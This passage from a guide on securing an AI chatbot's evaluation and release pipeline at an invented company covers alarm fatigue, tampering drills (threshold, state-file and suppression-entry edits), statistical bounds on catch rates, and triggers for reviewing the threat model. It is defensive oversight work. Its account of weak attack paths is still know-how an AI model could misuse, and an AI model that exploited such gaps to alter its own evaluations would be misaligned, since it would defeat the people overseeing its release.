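The first problem can also distort a formal assessment. Huang and colleagues score a control as missing if its evidence is not in the repository, which may make a well-run project look worse than it is. A team that limits its own scope to the repository makes the opposite mistake, because it never asks about the state file.

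Ignored alarms are the hardest problem to fix by instructing staff. If the manifest comparison raises 50 alarms a year, one of them is an attack, and staff look closely at one in ten, they have a 10% chance of investigating the attack. Ditz and colleagues mention that fatigue can impair the people who oversee an AI system, and a long run of harmless alarms is tiring. Sending routine changes through approval before they run would prevent most of the 50 alarms, and the team could then investigate the rest.

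### Testing the controls with drills

In a drill, someone makes a harmless, unapproved change and the company records what happens. For example, the head of security could raise the sample from 2,000 conversations to 2,001, move the position marker back by one conversation, or add a suppression entry that matches nothing. Two people should know the plan and how to reverse the change, and the company should rerun the evaluation before it uses that night's verdict.

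Each drill tests whether the check detected the change, whether the release system held the verdict, and whether a person found the cause and how long that took. If the change raises an alarm but the release isn't held, the drill counts as a miss. Drills can also test whether staff refuse and report improper requests. With an executive's agreement, the head of security could have that executive ask an engineer to raise a threshold for one night.

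Catching every change in a few drills is weaker evidence of a high catch rate than it seems. If the true catch rate is p and the drills are independent, the chance of catching all n changes is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on the catch rate is the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time, or p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Drills, all caught | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
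| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

After ten catches in ten drills, the company can therefore claim only that its catch rate is at least about 74%. If it misses one of the ten, that bound falls to about 61%. At one drill a month, 29 drills would take almost two and a half years, and the pipeline would change so much in that time that the early results would be weak evidence about the current one.

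The bound also applies only to the kinds of change tested in the drills. Ten drills that edit the threshold don't test edits to the state file. If the company spreads ten drills evenly over five attack paths, each path has two catches and a lower bound of 22%. An attacker who knows the pipeline will choose the weakest path, so the average catch rate can be misleading.

A hash comparison gives the same result every time for the same kind of change, so one drill per setting after each change to the checking program is probably enough. People's responses vary with the hour, the workload and the person on duty, so the company should use most of its drills to test them, including some at night and shortly before a launch.

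### When to review the threat model

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, calls for regular reviews of threat models and requires threat modelling to address the risks that arise whenever someone adds or updates a setting. A team that makes 200 configuration changes a year can't hold a full review for each one, but the approver can check whether a change affects write access, what the job trusts, or any exclusion. If it does, the owner reviews the affected part of the threat model before the change takes effect.

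Other events should also start a review:

- the team changes the judge, the CI/CD platform or the place where it stores state;
- an administrator leaves, or one person takes on two roles that the count treats as separate;
- the chatbot gains a tool that can run code or write files;
- a supplier reports a break-in, or a public report describes a new way to get round one of the controls;
- somebody turns off a review rule, even for an hour;
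- the company misses a drill, or the violation count changes without an explanation;
- a bank, regulator or other new reader starts to rely on the verdict, which makes a false pass more valuable.

Turning a lapsed review rule back on doesn't cover the changes made while it was off. SLSA therefore requires the organisation to re-establish the control from a new version of the code. The invented company should likewise check every setting that changed during the gap and rerun any evaluation used to decide a release in that time.
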